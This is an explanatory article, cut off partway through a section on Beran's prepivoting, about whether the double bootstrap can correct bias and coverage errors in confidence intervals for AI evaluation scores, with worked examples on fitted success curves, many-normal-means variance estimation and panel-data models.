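# Can the double bootstrap correct bias in confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores?

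## What does a confidence interval for an AI evaluation score claim?

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure that should capture an unknown quantity in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. AI evaluators attach these intervals to test results such as the share of coding problems a model solves, the rate at which it behaves unsafely, or its place on a capability scale. One common procedure is the bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets, recomputes the score on each, and uses the spread of the results to measure the score's uncertainty. The bootstrap can go wrong, particularly when the score tends to be too high or too low. The double bootstrap, a proposed remedy, runs a second round of simulation from each simulated data set to measure the first round's error and correct for it.

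Whether the double bootstrap works for AI evaluation scores depends on what the confidence interval is meant to cover, which is not obvious.

### A score read off a curve

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 40 tasks, four at each difficulty level from 1 to 10, and records one success or failure per task. The evaluator could simply report the share solved. Alternatively, they could fit a model of outcomes, meaning a probability model for whether the system succeeds on a task. A standard choice is the logistic curve:

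P(success at difficulty x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·x)))

Here a sets how well the system does on the easiest tasks, and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get harder. If the best fit has a = 3 and b = 0.6, the fitted chance of success is 86% at difficulty 2 and 14% at difficulty 8. The score is the difficulty at which the fitted chance is 50%, which is x = a/b = 5.

The fitted curve implies an average pass rate of about 45% on these 40 tasks. Dropping the three hardest levels raises that average to 61% for the same system and the same curve, but the crossing point stays at 5. However, the crossing point depends on the curve having the right shape, and calculating it requires dividing one estimated number by another.

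Time horizons are scores of this kind, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes a human. So are capability indices that estimate many systems' abilities together. Some fitted scores have no difficulty axis. For example, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the success probabilities of a benchmark's questions, then uses the fit to estimate quantities such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

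### Estimand, bias, standard error, coverage

The estimand, θ, is the true quantity that a reported score is meant to estimate. In the example, θ is the point where the system's real success curve crosses 50%, and the reported 5 is the estimate, θ̂.

Bias, standard error and coverage describe what would happen if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh data. The bias of the score is the average gap between estimate and estimand, E(θ̂) − θ. The standard error is the standard deviation of θ̂ over the repetitions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains θ. It describes the procedure for computing intervals, not any single interval, because a particular interval, such as 3.9 to 6.9, either contains θ or doesn't.

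Bias lowers a confidence interval's coverage without changing its width. If an estimate has a normal distribution and a bias as large as its standard error, the usual 95% interval covers θ only 83% of the time, and nearly all the misses fall on the same side. For this reason, Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, says a 95% interval should miss 2.5% of the time on each side, not just 5% of the time overall, since people almost always use a result in one direction.

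Evaluators don't know θ in a real evaluation, so they can't observe coverage and must check it by simulation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, keeps the benchmark fixed, simulates 1,000 re-evaluations with four random attempts per question, and counts how often each type of interval contains the true mean.

### What varies between repetitions

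The estimand depends on whether we keep the benchmark fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, the simplest interval on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

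The algebra is short. Let n tasks have success probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Write σ² for the variance of these probabilities across tasks and w for the average of p(1 − p), and run each task m times. The variance of the average score is then, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set it out:

- (σ² + w/m) / n, if a repetition means new tasks from the same population;
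- w / (n·m), if a repetition means the same tasks again.

More runs per problem shrink only the term that contains w. An evaluator who pools all N = n·m runs as if they were independent gets a variance of (σ² + w) / (n·m), which matches neither formula. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, differences between problems made up 74% of σ² + w. By the formulas, the pooled interval is then about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. They measured factors of 2.05 and 1.96. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by at most 14% compared with a single run.

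*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Rerunning the benchmark gives exactly 50% every time, so the score on those fixed tasks has no sampling noise. If the tasks were freshly drawn for each run, the score would vary as much as the share of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

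Run-to-run variation matters more when the interval is for the difference between two models' scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually dominates, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other and its difficulty cancels in the difference. On the MATH500 benchmark, prediction noise was around twice the data noise. Repeated runs therefore make a comparison considerably more precise, though they add little precision to a single score on new tasks.

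Tasks also come in families, such as maths problems made from the same template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew 100 maths problems either from 100 templates, one from each, or from 10 templates, ten from each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. An interval that treated the problems as independent stayed the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

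Another source of uncertainty, easy to overlook, is the task difficulties on the curve's horizontal axis. People can assign them by hand, or an evaluator can estimate them from which systems solved which tasks. Keller and colleagues estimated them from the results of 22 language models, and their estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Difficulties estimated this way depend on the set of models as well as on the questions. A different set of 22 models would have shifted the tasks along the axis, and the 50% crossing point with them.

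| What changes between repetitions | What stays fixed | The estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Tasks and their difficulties | The system's true score on these tasks |
| Runs and tasks | The scale of difficulty | Its true score on the population of tasks |
| Runs, tasks and the systems that set difficulties | The population of systems | Its true score on the scale that this population would define |

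Each row normally requires a wider interval than the row above it. An interval is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which row it applies to, and no resampling method can choose the row for them.

### Where the textbook interval fails

Most benchmark papers report no interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 of them in which only 16% reported any statistics. Draft NIST guidelines now ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. Those who comply mostly reach for the normal interval, which for a pass rate θ̂ on N independent tasks is

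θ̂ ± 1.96 · √(θ̂(1 − θ̂) / N)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results has an approximately normal distribution. This approximation can be poor when a benchmark has few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks for advanced abilities often have only tens to hundreds of tasks because good tasks are expensive to write. With 20 tasks, the formula gives a system that solves all of them an interval of zero width, as if its success were certain. If a system solves only 3, the lower end of its interval is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

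These problems are part of a more general shortfall in coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. Even at 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Part of the reason is that the estimated standard error depends on the score itself. When luck pushes a system's score up towards 100%, the estimated standard error shrinks, and the interval is then too short to include the true rate.

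For a plain pass rate, there are good replacements for the standard interval. The Wilson interval computes the standard error at each candidate value of θ instead of at the estimate, and for 20 successes out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. Bayesian intervals with a flat prior do about as well. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all the sizes tested. The Wilson formula applies only to proportions, so evaluators turn to simulation for a ratio like a/b.

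### The two bootstraps

Ideally, we would learn how θ̂ varies by running the evaluation thousands of times. The bootstrap simulates those runs by drawing data from an estimate of the data's whole distribution. Hesterberg calls the underlying idea of substituting an estimate for something unknown the plug-in principle. Statisticians already use it when they put an estimated standard deviation into a formula.

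The nonparametric bootstrap uses the observed tasks as that estimate. For the 40-task example:

1. Draw 40 tasks with replacement from the original 40, each with its difficulty and its outcome. Some tasks will appear twice or more, others not at all.
2. Refit the logistic curve to the new data set and read off its crossing point, θ̂∗.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 for routine use.
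4. Take the spread of θ̂∗ around θ̂ as a stand-in for the unknown spread of θ̂ around θ.

The parametric bootstrap uses the fitted curve:

1. Fit the curve to the real data, giving a = 3 and b = 0.6.
2. Keep the 40 difficulties, and simulate a new outcome for every task from the fitted curve. A task at difficulty 2 succeeds with probability 0.86, one at difficulty 8 with probability 0.14.
3. Refit the curve to the simulated outcomes and read off θ̂∗.
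4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and use the spread of θ̂∗ around θ̂ as before.

Both versions centre on θ̂, so running either one longer does not improve the estimate of θ. The nonparametric version assumes that the 40 tasks represent their population. It can be fragile because about one resample in 70 will contain no task from a given difficulty level. The parametric version keeps every level in every data set, but it simulates all outcomes from a curve that the evaluator chose and estimated.

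The row chosen in the table determines what to resample. *Green Shielding* (2026) resamples question-run pairs, treating them as exchangeable. When a question has several runs, Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of pooling gives intervals that are wrong in both directions. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark for AI agents, averages three runs on each of its 146 tasks and treats the averages as the sample, which fits a claim about new tasks. If tasks share a source, the evaluator should resample whole sources, which works only if there are enough of them. In one of Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, all 40 tasks came from a single code repository, so every resample contained the same repository and coverage was zero.

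### Three intervals from the same simulations

Suppose the original estimate is 5, and 10,000 refits give crossing points θ̂∗ with a 2.5% quantile of q(0.025) = 3.9 and a 97.5% quantile of q(0.975) = 6.9. There are several ways to turn these numbers into a 95% interval.

The **percentile interval** uses the quantiles as they stand:

[q(0.025), q(0.975)] = [3.9, 6.9]

The **basic interval** starts from the errors. It assumes that θ̂ − θ behaves like θ̂∗ − θ̂, and subtracts the quantiles of θ̂∗ − θ̂ from the estimate:

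[2θ̂ − q(0.975), 2θ̂ − q(0.025)] = [3.1, 6.1]

The basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval. The simulated scores extend further above 5 than below it, so the basic interval extends further below.

The **studentized interval**, or bootstrap t, measures each error in units of its own standard error. Every simulated data set gets a value t∗ = (θ̂∗ − θ̂) / s∗, where s∗ is the standard error computed from that data set. With s for the standard error in the original data, the interval is

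[θ̂ − t(0.975)·s, θ̂ − t(0.025)·s]

where t(0.025) and t(0.975) are quantiles of t∗. If s = 0.75 and the quantiles are −2.4 and 1.8, it runs from 3.65 to 6.8. The method needs a standard error for every simulated data set. Where no formula supplies one, a further bootstrap inside each data set can.

So the same simulations put the upper end at 6.9, 6.1 or 6.8, depending on the recipe. The error in one-sided coverage typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a percentile or basic interval, and in proportion to 1/N for a studentized interval. Hesterberg tested how much data each recipe needs, for the mean of a strongly skewed (exponential) population, before it misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. The studentized interval needed about 100 observations, the percentile interval about 2,400, and the basic interval more than 8,000. A sample mean has no bias, so this test ranks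 the recipes only by how well they handle skewness.

The ordinary bootstrap has done poorly on AI evaluation data when N is small. Bowyer and colleagues found that percentile bootstrap intervals fell short of their nominal coverage, much as normal-approximation intervals did. Arawjo compared several bootstrap variants on simulated and real evaluation scores, found them overconfident in nearly all cases, and advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. Ye applied the percentile bootstrap to scores that average a function of each task's estimated success rate, and its intervals under-covered in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

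Bias alone can produce failures like Ye's. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any given attempt. Its true pass@100 is 63%. An evaluator who runs each task 32 times will see no successes on most tasks and estimate their success rates as zero. Putting the estimated rates into the formula for pass@100 gives 27% on average. The bootstrap resamples the tasks with replacement but reuses the same estimated rates, so its interval is centered around 27%.

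## How does a parametric bootstrap interval inherit the fitted model's bias?

Resampling tasks gave a pass@100 interval centred around 27%, when the true value was 63%. A parametric bootstrap would centre the interval even lower, because it refits to data simulated from a fit that was already too low. It would simulate 32 new runs of each task at that task's estimated success rate, so tasks with no successes would fail in every simulation, and many tasks with one success would have none in the simulated runs. Refitting to these runs gives a pass@100 of about 18% on average.

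### Two copies of the bias

The parametric bootstrap simulates data from the estimate θ̂, which was fitted to real data generated from θ. If the fitting procedure tends to underestimate the parameter, θ̂ will tend to fall below θ, and the estimates refitted to the simulated data will tend to fall below θ̂.

Suppose the bias is a constant b, whatever the true value. Then

θ̂ = θ + b + ε

θ̂∗ = θ̂ + b + ε∗ = θ + 2b + ε + ε∗

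where ε and ε∗ are random errors with the same symmetric distribution around zero. The centre of each interval follows:

- The normal interval centres on θ̂, which is θ + b on average.
- The percentile interval centres on the middle of the simulated scores, θ̂ + b, which is θ + 2b on average.
- The basic interval centres on θ̂ − b, which is θ on average. The simulated errors θ̂∗ − θ̂ are off by b, and subtracting them from θ̂ takes b out.

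A bias as large as the standard error, which cuts the normal interval's coverage from 95% to 83%, cuts the percentile interval's to 48%.

Much smaller biases matter too. Hesterberg illustrates this with a 90% interval for an estimate that is biased upward by a fifth of a standard error. A correct interval would run from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it. The percentile interval instead runs from 1.44 below to 1.84 above, so it is shifted up when it should be shifted down. It lies entirely above the true value about 11% of the time and entirely below it 2% of the time, when each figure should be 5%.

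One remedy is to shift the percentile interval. Luu, Susko and Ho (2024), in *Nonparametric Inference Framework for Time-dependent Epidemic Models*, estimate b by the average of θ̂∗ minus θ̂ and show that twice this estimate must be subtracted from each end of the interval. The basic interval needs no such adjustment, because a bias shared by the real and simulated errors cancels out. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which studies intervals for the performance of medical-imaging AI, motivates the basic interval in the same way.

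### An example with five runs per task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a system's score on a task changes from one run to the next. They have n = 100 tasks, each with its own mean score, and they run each task m = 5 times. Write z for the score on run t of task i, and assume

z_it ~ N(η_i, φ)

where η_i is the task's mean and φ is the run-to-run variance, the same for every task. The estimand is φ. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott posed this problem in 1948, and statisticians know it as the problem of many normal means.

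Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, estimates each η_i by the average of that task's five scores, z̄_i. It estimates φ by the average squared deviation from those averages:

φ̂ = (1/nm) · Σ_i Σ_t (z_it − z̄_i)²

The variance estimate φ̂ is too small on average. A task's average minimises the total squared distance to its five scores, so that total is smaller than it would be around the true mean. The expected value of φ̂ is φ·(m − 1)/m, which is 0.8 when m = 5 and the true variance is 1. Hesterberg groups this kind of bias with that of the unadjusted R² of a regression, which is too high because the analyst chooses the coefficients to maximise it.

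Adding tasks would not reduce the bias, because each new task has its own mean to estimate from five runs. φ̂ would only cluster more tightly around 0.8. With 100 tasks its standard error is 0.057, so the bias is already three and a half standard errors.

Now take a typical data set, with φ̂ = 0.8, and run the parametric bootstrap:

1. For each task, simulate five new scores from a normal distribution with mean z̄_i and variance 0.8.
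2. Recompute the task averages from the simulated scores, and then the variance around them. The new averages again sit too close to their own scores, so φ̂∗ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average.
3. Repeat many times. About 95% of the refitted values fall between 0.55 and 0.73.

None of those values is near 1, and few if any reach 0.8. The table gives the intervals for this data set and the coverage each recipe would have over repeated data sets of the same size. The coverages follow from the exact distribution of φ̂, since nmφ̂/φ is chi-squared with n(m − 1) degrees of freedom.

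| Nominal 95% interval | Range when φ̂ = 0.8 | Centre | Coverage of φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the bootstrap standard error | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.80 | 4% |
| Percentile | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.64 | about 0% |
| Basic | 0.87 to 1.05 | 0.96 | 71% |
| Studentized | 0.87 to 1.15 | 1.01 | 95% |

The bootstrap's estimate of the bias is 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16. Luu and colleagues subtract this twice from the percentile interval, which moves its centre to 0.96, because subtracting it once would only move the centre back to 0.80.

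### The percentile interval in practice

Economists often use models with a separate parameter for every unit, such as a person or firm observed over several years. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Bootstrap inference for fixed-effect models*, warn that Bradley Efron's original percentile interval does not have correct coverage for these models. They recommend the basic interval, which they prove valid for large data sets under certain conditions.

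In their first draft, Higgins and Jochmans (2022) called the basic interval "the usual percentile method", and the abstract said that no adjustment for bias was necessary. This fairly summarizes their result for the basic interval, but an evaluator who took "percentile method" to mean Efron's interval would double the bias.

Their empirical example shows how far apart the two can be on real data. They modelled whether each of 1,461 married American women was in the labour force in each year from 1979 to 1988, with a separate intercept for every woman. The main coefficient measures how strongly participation in one year predicts participation in the next. Its maximum likelihood estimate was 0.76, but the median of the bootstrap refits was only about 0.35, and the basic interval ran from 1.07 to 1.25. Reflecting that interval around the estimate gives a percentile interval of about 0.26 to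 0.44. The same simulations therefore support either a weak dependence or a strong one, depending on how the interval is constructed, and neither interval contains the original estimate.

I would not read this as a general case for the basic interval, though.

Hesterberg advises against using the basic interval at all, because a bootstrap distribution can be lopsided for reasons other than bias. He compares distributions that reach about 1.4 standard errors below the estimate and 1.8 above. If bias is the cause, the correct 90% interval is the basic interval, which mirrors the distribution and runs from about 1.8 below to 1.4 above. If the cause is skewness in the data, the correct interval can run from 1.13 below to 2.75 above, so the basic interval is longer on the wrong side. If the cause is a nonlinear transformation of a well-behaved estimate, the percentile interval is correct.

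A score such as the crossing point a/b could involve all three. Comparing the median of the refits with the estimate is a partial check, because dividing by a noisy number can pull the average of the refits far from the estimate while leaving their median close to it. In the labour-force and variance examples, the median is also far from the estimate, so bias is clearly the main problem.

### Why the basic interval still misses

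The basic interval would centre on the true value if the bias were constant. In the variance example, the bias is −φ/5, so it varies with the quantity being estimated. It is −0.20 at the true value of 1 but −0.16 at 0.80, the value used in the simulations. Subtracting −0.16 from 0.80 gives 0.96, which falls short of the true value by 0.04, the difference between the two biases.

*Approximate Bias Correction In Econometrics*, by MacKinnon and Smith, defines a bias function that gives the bias of an estimate at each value of the parameter. An ordinary bootstrap evaluates this function once, at θ̂. One evaluation is enough to remove the bias if the function is flat, but generally it takes several.

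With m runs per task, the basic interval in this example centres near 1 − 1/m², which is 0.75 for two runs, 0.96 for five and 0.99 for ten. *Iterated-Bootstrap Inference For Panel-Data Models* (Heller and Jochmans, 2026) finds the same pattern in a wider class of models, where the original bias is of order 1/m and the bootstrap's estimate of it has a bias of order 1/m². A second level of simulation can estimate that remaining bias.

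Running each task more times quickly reduces the error, but adding more tasks makes coverage worse. Going from 100 to 1,000 tasks makes the basic interval much narrower but leaves its centre near 0.96, so coverage drops from 71% to 29%.

Higgins and Jochmans ran simulations that clearly show the effect of a changing bias. They kept the labour-force model, set the true coefficient to four different values, and generated 2,500 data sets for each value.

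| True coefficient | Bias of the estimate | Bias left after the bootstrap correction | Coverage of the basic 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.350 | 0.008 | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.381 | −0.010 | 97.0% |
| 1 | −0.434 | −0.038 | 92.1% |
| 1.5 | −0.501 | −0.077 | 78.2% |

When the true coefficient is 1.5, the estimates average about 1.0, so the bootstrap measures the bias near 1.0, where it is −0.43, instead of at 1.5, where it is −0.50. That predicts a leftover bias of about −0.07, close to the reported −0.077. The correction is still a large improvement, since the uncorrected normal interval had zero coverage in all four cases. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026), which extends the approach to more complicated models, notes that bias correction by parametric bootstrap has only asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as the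 data grow without limit.

The studentized interval avoids the problem in the variance example because the bias and the standard error are both proportional to φ, so the bias is the same number of standard errors at φ = 0.8 as at φ = 1. Most models lack this property. Studentized intervals had worse coverage than basic ones in the labour-force simulations.

### Centre and width

The basic interval covers the true variance only 71% of the time, partly because its centre is off by 0.04 and partly because it is too narrow. With the right width, the error in the centre would leave coverage at about 91%. The interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the spread of the simulated estimates is proportional to the variance used to simulate them, so their standard deviation is 0.045, while that of φ̂ is 0.057. Second, correcting the bias adds noise, because the centre of the interval is roughly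 1.2 × φ̂ and so varies 1.2 times as much as φ̂ does. Together these make the interval about two-thirds as wide as it should be. MacKinnon and Smith caution that reducing an estimator's bias can increase its variance, and the width of the basic interval doesn't account for that increase.

A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow even when its centre is right. Suppose the evaluator uses the same 500 runs to estimate the system's average score on these 100 tasks. The average is unbiased, so its bootstrap interval has the right centre. But the simulated runs have a variance of 0.8 instead of 1, which makes the interval 11% too narrow and lowers its coverage to about 92%. The interval misses the true value 4% of the time on each side, so shifting it would reduce the misses on one side but increase them on the other. By contrast, the basic interval for φ has the wrong centre, and it lies entirely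 below the true value 27% of the time and entirely above it 2% of the time.

Hesterberg calls this kind of shortfall narrowness bias. For a regression with p coefficients and N observations, resampling the residuals gives standard errors that are too small by a factor of √((N − p)/N). With 500 runs and 100 task means, the factor is 0.89, which is the same 11% shortfall. The shortfall normally shrinks as the sample grows. For the mean of a normal population, the percentile interval misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side with 10 observations and 2.8% with 80. Adding tasks does not shrink the shortfall here, because each task adds five runs and one more mean, so p/N stays at one-fifth.

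Multiplying the variance estimate φ̂ by m/(m − 1) removes its bias exactly, without simulation. Zhou and colleagues apply this factor when they estimate run-to-run variance on programming problems, and Wang stresses the need for a correction when there are few runs per question. With five runs the factor is 5/4, which turns 0.8 back into 1. If the evaluator also simulates from the corrected variance, the interval for the average score has the right width. A crossing point like a/b has no such exact factor, so its bias has to be estimated by approximation or simulation.

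## How does a second level of resampling correct the interval?

The ordinary bootstrap's correction is slightly wrong when the bias at θ̂ differs from the bias at θ, and a second level of simulation can estimate the error. Every data set simulated from the fitted model has a known true score, θ̂, so the evaluator can run the complete bootstrap procedure on each one and compare the result with θ̂. This is called the double bootstrap because the procedure simulates new data from data that were already simulated.

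### The algorithm

Take the 40-task example again, where the score is the difficulty at which a system's chance of success is 50%.

1. Fit the curve to the real data. This gives a = 3, b = 0.6 and a crossing point θ̂ = 5.
2. Simulate B new sets of 40 outcomes from the fitted curve. These are the first-level data sets.
3. Refit the curve to each of them, which gives B crossing points θ̂∗. One refit might have a = 2.8 and b = 0.5, so that its crossing point is 5.6.
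4. From each refitted curve, simulate C further sets of 40 outcomes, the second-level data sets. For the refit just described, a task at difficulty 2 succeeds with probability 0.86 and one at difficulty 8 with probability 0.23.
5. Refit the curve to each second-level data set, which gives B × C crossing points θ̂∗∗.

An ordinary bootstrap stops after step 3. Step 4 must simulate from the refitted curves, because simulating from the original curve again would only produce more first-level data sets. The evaluator has one data set, doesn't know the curve that generated it, and must simulate from a fit. Step 4 reproduces this situation for each first-level data set, except that the curve that generated it is known.

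In the nonparametric version, the evaluator draws tasks with replacement from the real data and then draws again from each resample. *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (Chang and Hall, 2014) analyses this version, but the formulas for using the results are the same for both versions.

An evaluator can use the second level of resampling to correct the estimate for bias more accurately, or to calibrate the interval by adjusting its nominal level until its simulated coverage matches the target.

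### Correcting the bias estimate

Write M₁ for the average of the first-level estimates θ̂∗ and M₂ for the average of the second-level estimates θ̂∗∗. The bootstrap's estimate of the bias is

b₁ = M₁ − θ̂

In the first-level data sets the true value is θ̂, so b₁ is their actual bias. An evaluator who had only one of those data sets would estimate the bias from the second level, and on average would get

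b₂ = M₂ − M₁

The bootstrap therefore misjudges the bias by b₂ − b₁ in the simulated data. If it misjudges the bias by the same amount in the real data, then the real bias is not b₁ but b₁ − (b₂ − b₁) = 2b₁ − b₂. Subtracting this from θ̂ gives

θ̂ − 2b₁ + b₂ = 3θ̂ − 3M₁ + M₂

which is the standard formula. The ordinary bootstrap correction, in the same notation, is θ̂ − b₁ = 2θ̂ − M₁.

In the example with five runs per task, the true run-to-run variance was 1, a typical estimate was 0.8, and the first-level estimates averaged 0.64. Each round of fitting multiplies the variance by 0.8 on average, so the second-level estimates average 0.512. The estimated bias is therefore b₁ = 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16 at the first level and b₂ = 0.512 − 0.64 = −0.128 at the second. The second level understates the simulated bias, b₁, by 0.032, and the first level understates the real bias, −0.20, by 0.04. Adjusting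 b₁ for the 0.032 shortfall changes the estimated bias to −0.192, and subtracting that from 0.8 gives a corrected variance of 0.992.

| Levels of simulation | Average estimate at the last level | Corrected variance | Shortfall from 1 | Shortfall with m runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/m |
| One | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1/m² |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 1/m³ |

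A third level would give 0.9984. With only two runs per task the sequence is slower: 0.5, 0.75, 0.875.

The ordinary bootstrap gives the value of MacKinnon and Smith's bias function at 0.8, and the second level gives its value at 0.64. The formula extends a straight line through these two points to 0.96, the value that the first correction reached. The bias function in this example is a straight line, so the result is the exact bias at 0.96. If the function were curved, the extrapolation would only be approximate.

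Heller and Jochmans prove that the error repeats in the same way in an autoregression, a less artificial model in which each unit's value in one period depends on its value in the period before. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5 and there are ten periods per unit, starting from zero. Leaving out terms of order 1/m³, their formulas give a bias of −0.185 in the original estimate, −0.170 at the first level and −0.155 at the second. The bias shrinks by 0.015 at each step, so doubling −0.170 and subtracting −0.155 recovers the original −0.185.

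In the labour-force simulations of Higgins and Jochmans, the bias varied nonlinearly with the true coefficient. When that coefficient was 1.5, the ordinary bootstrap correction left a bias of −0.077. By a rough projection from their bias figures, a second level would reduce this to about −0.02. The original estimates average 1.0, and the bias at that value is −0.43, so refits to bootstrap samples average about 0.57. Interpolation gives a bias of about −0.39 there, which brings the double-corrected estimate to about 1.48. The projection does not account for the bootstrap also re-estimating the 1,461 intercepts, so the actual bias could differ.

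Bias correction needs little second-level simulation. Only the average M₂ matters, and an average over thousands of first-level data sets is precise even if each has only one second-level data set. Chang and Hall show that the variance due to simulation is proportional to 4 + 1/C, where C is the number of second-level data sets per first-level data set, so increasing C from one to infinity reduces this variance by only a fifth. In the variance example, 10,000 first-level data sets with one second-level data set each would estimate the 0.992 to within about 0.001.

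A better-centred interval can still be too narrow. The basic interval for the variance had 71% coverage, and moving its centre from 0.96 to 0.992 without changing its width raises coverage only to about 78%. Calibration adjusts both the centre and the width.

### Calibrating the interval

To calibrate a basic interval for the crossing point, the evaluator continues from step 5:

6. For each first-level data set, compute a nominal 95% basic interval from its own estimate θ̂∗ and its own C second-level estimates.
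7. Count how many of the B intervals contain 5, the value behind all the first-level data sets.
8. Repeat the count for other nominal levels. This takes different quantiles but no new simulation.
9. Find the nominal level at which 95% of the intervals contain 5, and use it to compute the interval for the real data from the first-level estimates.

Suppose 90% of the nominal 95% intervals contain 5, and 95% of the nominal 98% intervals do. The evaluator would then report the nominal 98% interval as a 95% interval. They can also calibrate each end separately, so that the interval misses 2.5% of the time on each side.

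McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference*, calibrate the percentile interval instead. They find the quantiles of the second-level estimates that enclose θ̂ in 95% of first-level data sets, then apply the same quantiles to the first-level estimates. Calibration depends on quantiles within each first-level data set, so it needs many second-level data sets for each one. McCarthy and colleagues used 2,000 at both levels. Chang and Hall prove that calibrating with only one second-level data set for each first-level one leaves the coverage error at the same order of magnitude as an ordinary bootstrap.

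In the variance example, everything scales with the true variance, so the basic interval has the same coverage when the truth is 0.8 as when it is 1. The second level would therefore give the correct coverage, 71%, and the correct split of misses between the two sides. Calibrating each end then gives an interval of 0.87 to 1.15, which has exactly 95% coverage and matches the studentized interval.

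The lower end of the calibrated interval is easy to compute. It uses the 96.6% quantile of the first-level estimates in place of the 97.5% quantile. The upper end is harder because it uses the lower tail of those estimates, and reaching 1.15 requires a quantile of roughly one in a million. Even the smallest of 10,000 first-level estimates would only bring the upper end to about 1.12, and the interval would still lie entirely below the truth 6% or 7% of the time. *Smoothed and Iterated Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Parameter Vectors* (Ghosh and Polansky, 2013) runs into the same limit with a different method. It replaces the second level with a formula for the adjustment, and has to cap the nominal level when the formula gives a value above 100%.

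Calibrating the percentile interval would not work here, because its ends are always quantiles of the first-level estimates and the correct interval begins five standard deviations above their centre. McCarthy and colleagues quote Peter Hall's remark that calibrated percentile intervals seem to do better in simulations than calibrated basic ones, "for reasons that are not clear to us", but they work with regression slopes, where bias is a minor problem. When the bias is several standard errors, a basic or studentized interval is a better starting point.

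Higgins and Jochmans calibrated both of those on their labour-force data.

| Interval for the coefficient | One level | Calibrated with a second level |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.07 to 1.25 | 1.10 to 1.26 |
| Studentized | 1.05 to 1.21 | 1.10 to 1.34 |

Calibration moved both intervals up, which is the right direction because the simulations had shown that one level of simulation corrects too little when the coefficient is large. The lower ends now agree to two decimal places, but the upper ends are further apart than before.

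### Efron, Hall and Beran

Bradley Efron published the first double bootstrap in 1983, to estimate the error rate of classifiers. According to Chang and Hall, Hall (1986) first applied the method to coverage in *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals*, describing it as "simulating simulations". Loh developed calibration in 1987, and Rudolf Beran, in papers from 1987 and 1988, arrived at a double bootstrap through a method he called prepivoting.

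A pivot is a quantity whose distribution does not depend on any unknown parameter. In the variance example, the ratio φ̂/φ is a pivot because it has the same distribution whether φ is 1 or 100. The difference φ̂ − φ is not a pivot because it spreads out as φ grows. Simulating from the wrong parameter value does not change a pivot's distribution. Prepivoting transforms a quantity that is not a pivot into something closer to one.

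Start with the difference θ̂ − θ for some candidate value of θ. Its bootstrap counterpart is θ̂∗ − θ̂. Define

u₁(θ) = the share of first-level data sets in which θ̂∗ − θ̂ ≤ θ̂ − θ

If the bootstrap reproduced the distribution of θ̂ − θ perfectly, then at the true θ this share would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The candidates with u₁ between 0.025 and 0.975 would form a 95% interval, and in fact they form the basic interval. In practice u₁ is only roughly uniform. Beran's idea was to treat u₁ as a new starting quantity and bootstrap it in turn. For each first-level data set, the evaluator computes u₁∗, the share of its second-level estimates for which θ̂∗∗ − θ̂∗ ≤ θ̂∗ − θ̂. Then

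u₂(θ) = the share of first-level data sets in which u₁∗ ≤ u₁(θ)

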